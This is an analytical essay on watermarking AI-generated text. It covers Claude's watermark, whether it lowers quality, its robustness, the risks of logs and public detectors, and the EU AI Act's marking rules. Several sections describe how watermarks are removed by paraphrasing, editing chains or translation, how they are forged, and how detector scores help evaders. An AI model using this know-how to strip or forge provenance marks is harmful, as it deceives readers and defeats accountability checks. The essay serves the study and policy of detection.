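In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text and said, without qualification, that this does not affect quality. The technology writer John Gruber replied angrily in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argues that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, and that a writing tool should always pick the best word it can. A watermark, he objects, sometimes makes it pick another word for reasons unrelated to the reader. "By definition it must make text worse", he wrote, and the only question is how much.

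Defenders replied that models already draw at random from a range of good words rather than picking the best one, because always taking the likeliest word produces dull, repetitive prose. In their view, the watermark only changes where the random numbers come from. Anthropic compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different, but someone who knows pi could later work out that the moves came from its digits.

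Whether that reply succeeds depends on a property called non-distortion, or being "distortion-free". Dathathri and colleagues separate several meanings of it:

- For a single token, each candidate's chance of selection, averaged over the random numbers, equals the probability the model gave it.
- For a single response, the same holds for the response as a whole. SynthID-Text achieves this by switching the watermark off whenever the same four-token context comes up again within a response, since otherwise the same nudge would repeat and could send the text into loops.
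- For several responses, the same holds for the whole set.

The green-list method fails even the weakest of these. Suppose a model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and each has an even chance of being green. With δ = 2, the first word's probability falls to 83% when averaged over the possible lists. Gruber's "by definition" is right about this method and about a stronger setting of SynthID-Text, with more than two competitors per match, which Dathathri and colleagues offer for cases where detection matters more than quality.

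The objection is wrong about the ordinary setting when each response is judged on its own. The watermark leaves "overcast" with the same 60% chance it had before. The key will sometimes select the worse word, but an ordinary draw would have done so just as often. A reader with one response and no key therefore can't notice a difference, however closely they read. This follows from the mathematics, which is a much better reason to believe the claim than the thumbs data that Gruber reasonably found unimpressive.

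In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber (2026) conceded that models need randomness and that the defenders could be right, though he thought this very unlikely. He distinguished randomness meant to improve prose from randomness meant to track it, but this purpose can't affect the resulting sentence, which depends only on odds that are the same in both cases. He also complained that Anthropic treats exact wording as important in code and unimportant in prose, but the method has no separate rule for code. It has little effect on code because the model is nearly certain of each token, and it would have as little effect on a sentence of prose if the model were equally certain of the best word.

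Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, points to a limitation that the SynthID-Text paper describes in its supplement but mentions only briefly in the main article. The version tested guarantees non-distortion for only one response at a time. When it answers the same prompt several times, the answers resemble each other more than unwatermarked ones would, because the key stays the same and the same four preceding tokens always tilt the choice of the next token the same way. Someone who presses "retry" may therefore get something closer to the first attempt than they would without the watermark. A system that generates many drafts and keeps the best one also has less variety to choose from, which could lower overall quality, according to the supplement.

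Keyvan also reports a trial by a consultant, Natzir Turrado, who five times asked an open model with a SynthID-Text watermark for a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically. Five answers are too few to measure anything, but the result is what one would expect from the mechanism.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) provides better evidence, from Claude itself. In its experiment, Claude models wrote out a forty-digit number and then chose one of four fruits, thousands of times, with only the last digit changing. In September, before Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as watermarked, the share of answers naming the fruit it chose most often varied by 12 percentage points depending on the last digit. In November, after the listing, the same prompts gave a range of 47 points, and the pattern closely matched that of another watermarked Claude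 model. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation but can't confirm it without Anthropic's detector, and one older model that Anthropic also lists as watermarked showed no such shift. If the explanation is right, the watermark's effect would be visible only across many answers to the same question.

The EU experts Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, who co-chaired the drafting of the code of practice, sided with the defenders but said that quality does suffer in very short texts, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a Euractiv report. A non-distortionary watermark doesn't make a short text worse, but it goes undetected there. Their remark therefore makes most sense as a warning against a legal requirement for detection at 50 tokens, since providers would then have to bias the word choice strongly enough to make the watermark detectable.

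Anthropic's claim is sound for a single answer if its version of the watermark keeps the non-distortionary setting. The claim is too broad for people who generate many answers and compare them, and neither Anthropic nor Google has reported testing that loss on readers. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps the non-distortionary setting, because it hasn't published the watermark's settings. A regulator could ask for the settings without asking for the key, and knowing them would resolve more of this argument than collecting more user ratings.

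Gruber would also object to a mark that only the company holding the key can read, even if it didn't lower the quality of the text. No proof about odds can resolve this objection, because it is about who controls the evidence. It applies more strongly to the main alternative.

### Keeping a log instead

A service that stores everything it generates can identify its own text without a watermark. Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that when someone asks about a text, AI services search their past outputs for a close match in meaning, which could find the original even if the text had been paraphrased.

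For some texts, a log of the model's output would work better than a watermark. The two sentences quoted on the social network are too short for a statistical test, but if their wording is distinctive, a single match in the log is good evidence that the model wrote them. A log also doesn't change how the model chooses words, so it can't make the prose worse.

Checking text against a log of the model's outputs is unreliable for text that anyone might have written. Aaronson gives the example of a list of the first hundred primes. The list will be in the log because some user once asked for it, but that doesn't show where a particular copy came from. Stock phrases and standard letters raise the same problem, and the number of accidental matches grows with the log.

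The greater difficulty is privacy, even if the service only answers yes or no. Websites can check a password without keeping it by storing it in scrambled form, but this method only works for exact matches. A search of the log has to match fragments, because people edit what they get from a chatbot or use one paragraph of three. That would let someone guess at what another person's conversations contain and check the guess. For example, if the car park's developer suspected that a councillor had used a chatbot to draft a resignation letter, he could submit likely sentences until one matched. Limits on who may search, and how often, would make this harder, but a hacker could still steal the archive of everyone's conversations, or a court could demand it.

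A watermark of the kind Anthropic describes contains nothing about the user, so it exposes far less than a log does. Aaronson still favours keeping logs, mainly so that the police have reliable records to consult after a serious crime. That use is reasonable but narrow, and it doesn't justify opening the logs to teachers and editors who want to know who wrote an essay.

Aaronson also described to AXRP a much less intrusive form of logging, in which the service could let users create a permanent link to an authenticated copy of their own conversation. The reporter could then show her editor exactly what the model drafted, and no one else's conversations would be searched. Because users would choose whether to share the link, this would help honest writers prove how they used the model but wouldn't catch writers who hide their use.

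## What a watermark misses and what it cannot prove

Watermarks can fail in three ways for a school or newspaper that relies on them. Editing can remove the watermark, the text may never have had one, or the watermark may be present but mislead readers about who wrote the text. Stronger watermarks would help only with editing. They could also make mistakes about authorship more common, because a watermark that is hard to remove stays in a text after people have changed what it says.

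### How much editing a watermark survives

Some watermarks are too faint to detect even before anyone edits the text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) used the public version of SynthID-Text to watermark two open-weight models' answers to 500 open-ended questions, and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked answers. It found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code it did barely better than chance, partly because at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. This detector was simple, and Google's and Anthropic's may do better, but neither company has published error rates for the detector it runs. The EU's code of practice calls for watermarks on texts of 200 tokens or more, so a detector like this one would miss most of the shortest texts the code covers.

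Rewording a whole text hides a watermark far more often than light editing does. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested watermarked texts of about 360 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After software replaced about 10% of the words, the detectors missed 1.5% of the texts watermarked with Aaronson's method, 8.6% of those watermarked with green lists, and 34% of those watermarked with a two-key version of green lists. After a second model reworded the whole text, the detectors missed between 70% and 95%.

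Swapping in a few synonyms usually doesn't remove a watermark from a text of this length, although Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* suggests that it does. It can be enough if the text only just scored high enough to be flagged. The council article, for example, scored 4.2 because it had 60 more green tokens than chance would give. If the editor rewrites 15% of it in one block, about 51 of those extra tokens remain, the score falls to 3.6, and the detector no longer flags it.

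Published detection rates vary so widely that they mean little without the model, text length and false positive rate behind them. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested ten watermarking methods on three models. Citing its results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) report that detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% of unaltered texts to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, and that one rewording by ChatGPT brought every method below 30%. Detection also varied by model. Under identical attack conditions, the detector identified 86% of texts with green-list watermarks from one model and 33% from another.

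Watermarks did even worse in Tamim and Khan's own test, where the detectors missed 70% to 83% of watermarked texts before any paraphrasing. Only one of 200 paraphrases of texts the detectors had caught kept its watermark. Those paraphrases came from just 20 original texts, so the test is better evidence of how badly a watermark can perform than of how one usually performs.

Translation replaces every token in a text. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) found that the watermark signal dropped sharply for all three methods it tested, even when the text was translated into a closely related language. Some newer methods attach the watermark to the meaning of whole sentences, whereas the watermarks in Gemini and Claude work token by token. *SAMark* (2026) reports that its sentence-level watermark stayed detectable under heavy paraphrasing, while most of the ten methods it was compared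 with did not.

A watermark is also harder to detect when the marked text is a small part of a longer document. A 400-token passage with 65% green tokens scores 6 by itself. In otherwise unmarked text, the same passage gives a 900-token document a score of 4 and a 4,000-token report a score of 1.9. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) search for watermarked regions instead of scoring the whole document, and they report confident detection even in heavily mixed documents. Testing many regions creates more chances for a false alarm, so this kind of detector needs stronger evidence from each one.

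### Could any watermark withstand a determined evader?

All these results concern particular watermarks. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can be "strong", meaning that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse. They start from the observation that a cheating student doesn't need a paraphrase of the watermarked essay, because any essay that would get the same grade will do. The argument then has four steps:

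1. The evader can judge quality, at least well enough to tell whether a changed text is as good an answer as the text before the change. Zhang and colleagues reason that checking is easier than writing, so even the watermarked model could act as the judge.
2. The evader can make small changes that sometimes preserve quality. Most attempts may fail, since the evader can discard them.
3. A long enough chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and the end of the chain no longer depends on where it began.
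4. The evader makes the changes without the key, so the final text has no connection to it. The detector will therefore flag that text only as often as it flags any unrelated text, which is its false positive rate.

The second step is hard to deny for any text that can hold a watermark. If only one answer is acceptable, the evader can't change it, but the model couldn't have watermarked it either. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks. The average green-list score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, while GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the changed texts only slightly worse.

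*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions about judging quality and about long chains of changes. After 100 to 1,000 rounds of changes, language models could still identify which of two originals a text had come from in all 4,555 trials. The best automated judge of quality agreed with human ratings about 77% of the time. The attack, guided by a judge that needed less computing power, removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded the texts that had become worse.

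This is good evidence that the general attack was slow and unreliable in 2025, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. Ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each pairing of watermark and attack, and in one pairing the attack still succeeded nearly half the time after review. A text can also lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. Plain rewording worked far more often for Milis and colleagues, although they measured the damage to the text with software rather than human readers. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, so a figure for the judges of 2025 will not hold for long.

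Zhang and colleagues still see uses for a "weak" watermark, one that survives only certain kinds of change. It can keep AI text out of training data, trace an exact copy, and make cheating or mass misinformation less convenient, though they add that it "will not foil a determined attacker". Their argument holds for uses that depend on what most people do when they aren't thinking about detection. A newsroom can notice that a contributor has pasted in a chatbot's draft, and a researcher can estimate a minimum for how much of a website came from one company's models. A weak watermark also helps a little against high volumes of AI text, because rewording every text adds a step, though an easy one. It does very little against fraud or organised manipulation, where people have a reason to take that step, and in schools it would mostly catch careless students.

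### Text that never had a watermark

Evaders can use a model that doesn't add a watermark instead of removing one. Text can also lack a watermark for innocent reasons. Anthropic's examples include text that a model generated before Anthropic added marking to it and text from products that don't support marking.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because whoever runs the model controls the random draw that carries the watermark and can leave the watermark out.

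Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out that such a mark has to survive routine changes to open models, such as compression, merging with other models and fine-tuning (further training on new data). They found that existing methods were not durable.

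*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) makes some progress by changing the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each token, so that the model favours tokens on a green list. The meaning of the text so far determines which of a fixed set of lists applies, so paraphrases tend to use similar lists. The developer releases the changed model, keeps the original private, and tests a text by comparing how likely its words are under each model.

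At a 1% false positive rate, their detector caught at least 99% of untouched texts. After paraphrasing, it caught 91% from one model and 79% from another. Compressing the models made almost no difference. After ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions, the detector still caught all the news-like text from one of the models but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The lower figure is more worrying because people mostly use chatbots to answer instructions. Detection falls further with more fine-tuning. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that detection of its own built-in watermark was 70% after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, even at a looser false positive rate of 5%. The best earlier methods reached 48% and 23%.

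Text quality is a smaller obstacle. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a balance of quality and detectability close to that of watermarks applied during generation. But OpenStamp cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, because nobody can recall the unmarked copies people have downloaded. OpenStamp's detector also has no single false positive rate for all human writing, because scores on unwatermarked text vary with the source. Legislators could require built-in watermarks in future open-weight models, but should expect them to label mainly the output of people who make few changes to the model.

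### What a positive result proves

A positive result from Claude's detector means that Claude probably processed the passage. According to Anthropic, Claude may have written it, or may have proofread, translated or summarised a person's writing. Axios gives the example of a press office that drafts its own release and asks Claude to clean it up.

These uses probably don't all leave an equally strong watermark. A model that corrects commas mostly copies the original text, which leaves it little choice of words, so the watermark should be faint. A translation should carry about as strong a watermark as an article written from scratch, because the model chooses every word. Outsiders cannot yet check this. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a detector's false positive rate applies to text with no watermark, and that there are few published error rates for human writing that a model has edited.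 They also note that when OpenAI explained in 2024 why it was withholding its own text watermark, it expressed concern about people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help.

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects that watermarks give an all-or-nothing result, which doesn't suit text written partly by a person and partly by AI. The verdict is all-or-nothing, but the underlying score falls gradually as people edit the text. Publishing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the text's length and how freely the model could choose its words.

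A positive result also does not show that the text still means what it did when the model wrote it. *DualGuard* (2025) found that inserting harmful content changed watermarked texts about as much as paraphrasing did, so the two are hard to tell apart using existing watermarks. If someone changes the council's vote from 5–2 in favour to 5–2 against, the other 799 or so tokens still carry the watermark, and a reader may blame Claude or the reporter for the error.

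Someone can also put a watermark on text that the model never produced. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich learned to imitate a watermark for under $50 and planted it on human writing with a success rate above 80%. The risk varies greatly with the method. *StealthInk* (2025) reports that detectors accepted 29% of forgeries of its own watermark, compared with about 70% and 98% for two others. Milis and colleagues found that forgers who learned from a collection of outputs succeeded at most 3% of the time when the watermark's key used three preceding tokens, but succeeded with most texts when the key used two. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's settings, so they cannot say how well Claude's watermark would resist forgery.

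Forged watermarks can harm innocent people. An opponent could add one to a resident's own letter so that the council discards it, or to a defamatory passage so that a company gets the blame. Because forgery is possible, guilty people accused on the basis of a watermark can also claim that somebody else added it.

Courts would have further reasons to be cautious. Tamim and Khan compared three watermarking methods with the *Daubert* criteria, which American federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. None met more than two of the five criteria, and the main weakness was the lack of a stable, known error rate. Their SynthID-Text setup also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. The threshold they set probably explains this, but a defendant would be entitled to ask how the company had set its own.

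### Why a negative result proves almost nothing

According to UNU, the absence of a watermark "rules almost nothing out". Suppose that half of a batch of students' 200-token answers came from a watermarked model, and that the detector catches 39% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other half. When it finds nothing in an answer, the probability that the model wrote it falls only from 50% to 38%. If some students used models without a watermark, a negative result is even weaker evidence that a student wrote the answer.

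A school should not use a negative watermark result to clear a student or a positive one to find the student guilty. A platform that treats unmarked posts as human-written would reward people who deliberately avoided the watermark.

### Who should be able to run the detector

While the detector stays private, the company that sells the model also decides who may check a text and where to set the detection threshold. Nemecek and colleagues object that a wrongly accused person can challenge the result only with that company's tools. A public detector would help that person and readers of the council article, but it would also let an evader check whether a text still tests positive before publishing it.

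Milis and colleagues measured how much such access helps an attacker. For Aaronson's method, they found:

| What the public detector shows | Missed after full rewording | Missed after changes to 10% of words | Forgeries accepted after word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no public detector) | 70% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72% | 56% |

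A yes-or-no detector gives evaders a modest advantage, which a company could reduce by limiting the number of checks. Scores for each token make forgery practical, and Milis and colleagues found that a single overall score is about as risky. This is a problem for Nemecek and colleagues' proposal that companies release a detector that reports its score so that outsiders can measure its errors. A reasonable compromise, which they also mention, is to give the public a yes or no and give accredited auditors the scores.

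Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. A forger who works from the public detector strengthens only the public half, and the company can see the mismatch. Careful forgers still got up to 45% of texts past both checks when the public detector showed token scores, so splitting the watermark doesn't justify publishing those scores. Readers would also need longer texts, because the public half carries half the signal. By the square-root rule, the public detector needs about four times as much text as a detector with a single key.

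Cryptographers have tried to make a watermark that anyone can check but only the company can create. They start from the digital signature, a number computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot forge it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in the model's choice of wording, so their detector contains no secrets. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a public detector that doesn't reveal how to make the mark, but acknowledges that access to a detector makes the mark easier to remove.

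Editing can also defeat a watermark. An ordinary signature fails if a single character of the signed text changes, and according to Milis and colleagues, the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues works only if an unbroken stretch of the original remains. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses signatures that remain valid as long as changes stay within a set limit. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a publicly checkable watermark can survive editing if certain components exist, including a numerical summary of the text that stays the same under permitted edits. Milis and colleagues judge that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

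Even with a fast scheme, someone would have to decide which edits should invalidate the signature. Correcting a councillor's misspelt name and reversing the reported result of the vote can each take a few keystrokes, but only the change to the result should invalidate it.

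## Requiring AI companies to mark text: the European Union's rule

The European Union made marking compulsory before anyone had a text watermark that reliably survives rewording. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a form that software can read, and to make it possible to detect that AI generated or manipulated them. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the kind of content, the cost and accepted practice also count.

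Companies must both mark text and make the marks detectable. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that watermarked every reply but gave nobody a way to detect the watermark would break the rule. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there.

### Four requirements and a qualifier

The guidelines define the four requirements for all media together. Text has trouble with each of them.

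| Requirement | What it means | The difficulty with text |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The detector finds the provider's marks, and people can use it to recognise the provider's output | Most readers have no access to a detector |
| Reliable | Detection is accurate on unaltered content of every kind the system produces | Short or factual text holds little signal |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks | Rewording and translation remove most watermarks |
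| Interoperable | Detection works across companies, whatever technique each one uses | Each detector recognises one watermark |

The Commission assesses technical feasibility objectively. A solution is feasible if current technology and engineering can deliver it for the kind of content concerned, regardless of the company's size. Cost is considered separately. Providers don't have to adopt experimental techniques, but they do have to keep up as accepted practice improves.

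For text, this qualifier largely determines what the duty requires. The EU's code of practice lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among the ordinary operations that a mark should withstand, and the token-by-token watermarks in use today mostly withstand neither. Their providers can comply only because nothing better is accepted practice yet. If a sentence-level watermark like *SAMark* is shown to work outside the laboratory, the legal minimum will rise without new legislation. This is a sensible way to regulate a young technology, but it leaves companies and regulators to argue over when a technique has matured.

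### Dates, fines and enforcers

The duty takes effect in stages:

- **2 August 2026.** Systems that entered the EU market on or after this date had to comply at once. Providers don't have to go back and mark text their systems generated earlier.
- **2 December 2026.** The grace period ended for systems already on the market before August, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out.
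- **2 February 2027.** Companies that have signed the code of practice must have a way for detectors of different watermarks to work together.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. The 7% maximum given in some Chinese reports applies to practices the Act bans outright, according to a correction in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

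The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities supervise most of the others, such as a newsroom drafting tool a small company has built on someone else's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Poland's authority began work on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, 凤凰网 reports. It can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and fine them. By early December, the duty had applied to older systems for only a few days, too short a time to show how strictly regulators will enforce it.

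### What the code of practice requires for text

Article 50(2) doesn't name a marking technique. The practical detail is in the code of practice of June 2026, which companies can choose to sign. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may count their efforts in their favour when setting a fine, but following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

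For most content, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. If the reporter downloads her council article as a Word document, the service must attach signed metadata to the file and watermark the words. If she copies the same 800 tokens from the chat window, the watermark alone is enough, because free-form text can't carry metadata.

The watermark is compulsory for free-form text above 200 tokens. According to Uuk, Bontcheva told Euractiv that the drafters discussed this threshold with the major providers. The drafters also acknowledged in the code that a watermark may be less reliable in such a text than in a very long one. The code requires companies to assess the quality of all their marking techniques together, so that one can make up for another's weakness. This does little for free-form text, which usually has only one technique.

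A log of outputs could be the second, and the code mentions text as a case where logging may be appropriate, but logging is optional and never sufficient by itself. A company that keeps a log may record only outputs for this purpose, must let users control what it stores and for how long, and must delete entries that have served their purpose. These conditions answer much of the privacy objection to logs, but they also make logs less useful against concealment, since a user who wants to hide AI use could presumably decline to have anything recorded.

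Signatories also agree not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. This commitment doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, and it doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, which can reword a text on request but also have many other uses.

### Who may use the detector

Each signatory must offer a free detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but must keep the detector free for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups. The company must delete each submitted text immediately after checking it. On request, it must issue a digitally signed, time-stamped record of the result, which an editor could keep in case of a dispute.

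The code makes a large exception for free-form text. Until more reliable detectors become standard, a company may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results may mislead people.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 50(5) requires providers to inform the people exposed to the content, so the Commission's guidelines require that those people have the means of detection. A resident who reads the council article is exposed to it but can't check it. The Commission has nevertheless assessed the code as adequate. It also interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone wants to verify a text and opens the detector. Under that interpretation, the marking rule informs only people who already suspect that the content is AI-generated and, for text, only those who also qualify as experts.

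A public detector calls for caution because it helps people evade detection, and a misread result can harm an innocent writer. But in the tests by Milis and colleagues, a detector that answered only yes or no gave evaders a modest advantage, so the risk of evasion alone doesn't justify denying the public all access. The better argument for the restriction is that people would treat a positive result as proof.

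A provider may add a forensic detector to catch text that has lost its watermark. The code makes this optional because its drafters did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the requirements of Article 50(2). A provider therefore can't replace the watermark with a detector that recognises its own model's style.

### Making the detectors work together

An editor who wants to check the council article would at present have to query one company's detector after another. By February 2027 signatories must offer at least one way around this:

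- a standard access method, so that one query can go to every relevant detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of companies;
- something else that works about as well.

A signpost showing which detector to use is easy to add to a file. In free-form text, it would have to be a second pattern in the word choices, which would leave less freedom for the watermark. Sending the query to several detectors seems more practical, but it increases false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human-written text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Lowering that to about 1% would require a false positive rate of 0.1% for each detector. By Aaronson's formula for his own method, this takes about 50% more text, so if 200 tokens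 were just enough for one company's detector, ten detectors together would need about 300.

### No figure for an acceptable error rate

The code requires a "high level" of reliability and "low error rates" but sets no numerical threshold for either. Companies must measure their errors on texts of different lengths and subjects, and repeat the measurements after typical edits and plausible attacks. They may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Authorities can ask for the documentation and for access to the watermark and detector, but the code doesn't require companies to publish the results.

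The Commission knew the technology was unsettled. A European Commission (2026) study from May cautiously called existing techniques for marking text "promising", although marking would become compulsory within three months. Common standards for marking and for interoperable detection were still in preparation on 2 December, according to 凤凰网.

The code has good reason not to require a fixed detection rate, which would be unattainable for some texts and would push companies to distort the wording of others. But it could still require companies to publish their error rates, and the lack of a standard table for this is its most easily corrected weakness. Every provider would fill in the same table, giving detection rates at 200, 400 and 800 tokens, at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, for untouched, lightly edited, paraphrased and translated text. Schools and editors would then know how far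 to trust a result, and regulators could see which company had fallen behind.

### What the companies had done by December 2026

According to the European Commission's list of signatories, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking. Many are small firms, and some, such as Lufthansa and Getty Images, are not known for language models. The list matters mainly because it shows whether the few companies whose models generate most AI text have signed.

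| Company | Signed the marking section? | Text marking | Detector for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | On by default worldwide, in 19 listed models | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, announced in October; optional for API customers everywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Yes | SynthID-Text in Gemini | Public SynthID detector launched for images and video |
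| Microsoft, Meta, Mistral | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its watermark applies in its own apps, in its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude), and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including some released well before August. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings, such as "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choice is.

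OpenAI acted later and more narrowly. When it confirmed in July that it had signed, it was still "working to expand" its provenance measures to text, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). On 5 October it announced its own watermark, textGrain. Eligible users in the EU would get it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, over the following weeks, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default, and API customers everywhere have to turn on the watermark themselves.

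If the reporter writing about the car park works in Britain, a draft from a supported Claude model carries a watermark and a draft from ChatGPT normally doesn't, even if half the site's readers live in Ireland. It is unclear whether a regional default satisfies the Act. Article 50(2) covers "the outputs of the AI system", with no exception for users abroad. The Commission makes an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU, but only for providers whose systems are not on the EU market, and ChatGPT is on that market. OpenAI could answer that most text generated outside the EU never reaches anyone inside it. But no provider can tell, when its model writes a text, where people will read it, and a provider with a worldwide default doesn't need to know.

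OpenAI has disclosed more about errors than its rivals have. With a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The passages were about psychology, which leaves a model plenty of choice in wording, and the rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI also reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but it published no figures for that comparison.

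Editing also makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages of 200 tokens came from a watermarked ChatGPT and people wrote the rest. On unedited text, the detector correctly flags 80 of the 100 and mistakenly flags 9 of the other 900, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If users had changed a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT passages and the 17% detection rate applied, it would flag only 17 of the 100 and still 9 of the 900, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

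Before the code was final, the blogger mvidmar described Google as the only company with a text watermark in production. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists text among the media that the SynthID family covers, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google's public detector, released worldwide in October, is for images and videos. Google has persuaded OpenAI to use SynthID for images, but OpenAI has decided to build its own watermark for text. The leading companies therefore won't share a text watermark, which makes the February deadline harder to meet.

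Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have made the same commitments by signing. Signing doesn't show that a company has a watermark in use, and it is unclear how much of their text carried a watermark when the grace period ended.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are not on the list. They have broken no rule by staying off it, and the duty to mark still applies to any system they offer in the EU. But the authorities have more work to do, because they must examine each company's own solution instead of checking it against a known set of measures. People who want unmarked text will also look first to providers that have made no public commitment.

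### Open-source systems

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a chatbot released under an open licence still has to mark its text. The duty covers AI systems, and the Commission counts a model released for others to build on as a component of a system. A developer that publishes only a model's weights therefore doesn't have to build in a watermark, though the Commission encourages it.

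Whoever turns those weights into a product takes on the duty. If a company downloads an open-weight model, builds a writing app around it and offers the app in the EU under its own name, it is the provider and must add the watermark and supply the detector. A publisher that builds a drafting tool for its own newsroom can be both provider and deployer, because the Act also covers systems that an organisation develops and puts into service for its own use.

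This division makes technical sense because whoever runs a model decides whether to watermark its text, but it leaves private use uncovered. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop to write 500 letters to the council has no provider to mark the text and is unlikely to be a provider himself. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to require watermarks in the model's weights, but further training can gradually remove those watermarks.

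### Businesses that build on another company's model

Many writing tools run on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The company that sells such a tool under its own name is the tool's provider and is responsible for marking its text. The provider may rely on the model developer's watermark, detector and test results, but the authority will hold the provider accountable if they prove inadequate.

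How much work this takes depends on the model developer. A newsroom tool built on a current Claude model gets the watermark automatically. If the tool is built on OpenAI's API, its developer has to switch the watermark on, and a developer who has never heard of Article 50 will leave it off. Marking by default is the better design for a duty that falls on thousands of small companies, although opt-in marking lets companies with no EU customers avoid a feature they don't need.

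The tool's provider still needs to check a watermark inherited from the underlying model. If the tool sends Claude's draft through a second model to match the newspaper's style, the second model replaces most of the words, which removes most of the watermark. The provider also needs a detector that people can use, but it can't widen access to one that the model developer restricts. Anthropic gives selected businesses access to its detector for this purpose and advises all its customers to assess their own duties independently.

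### Is the duty proportionate?

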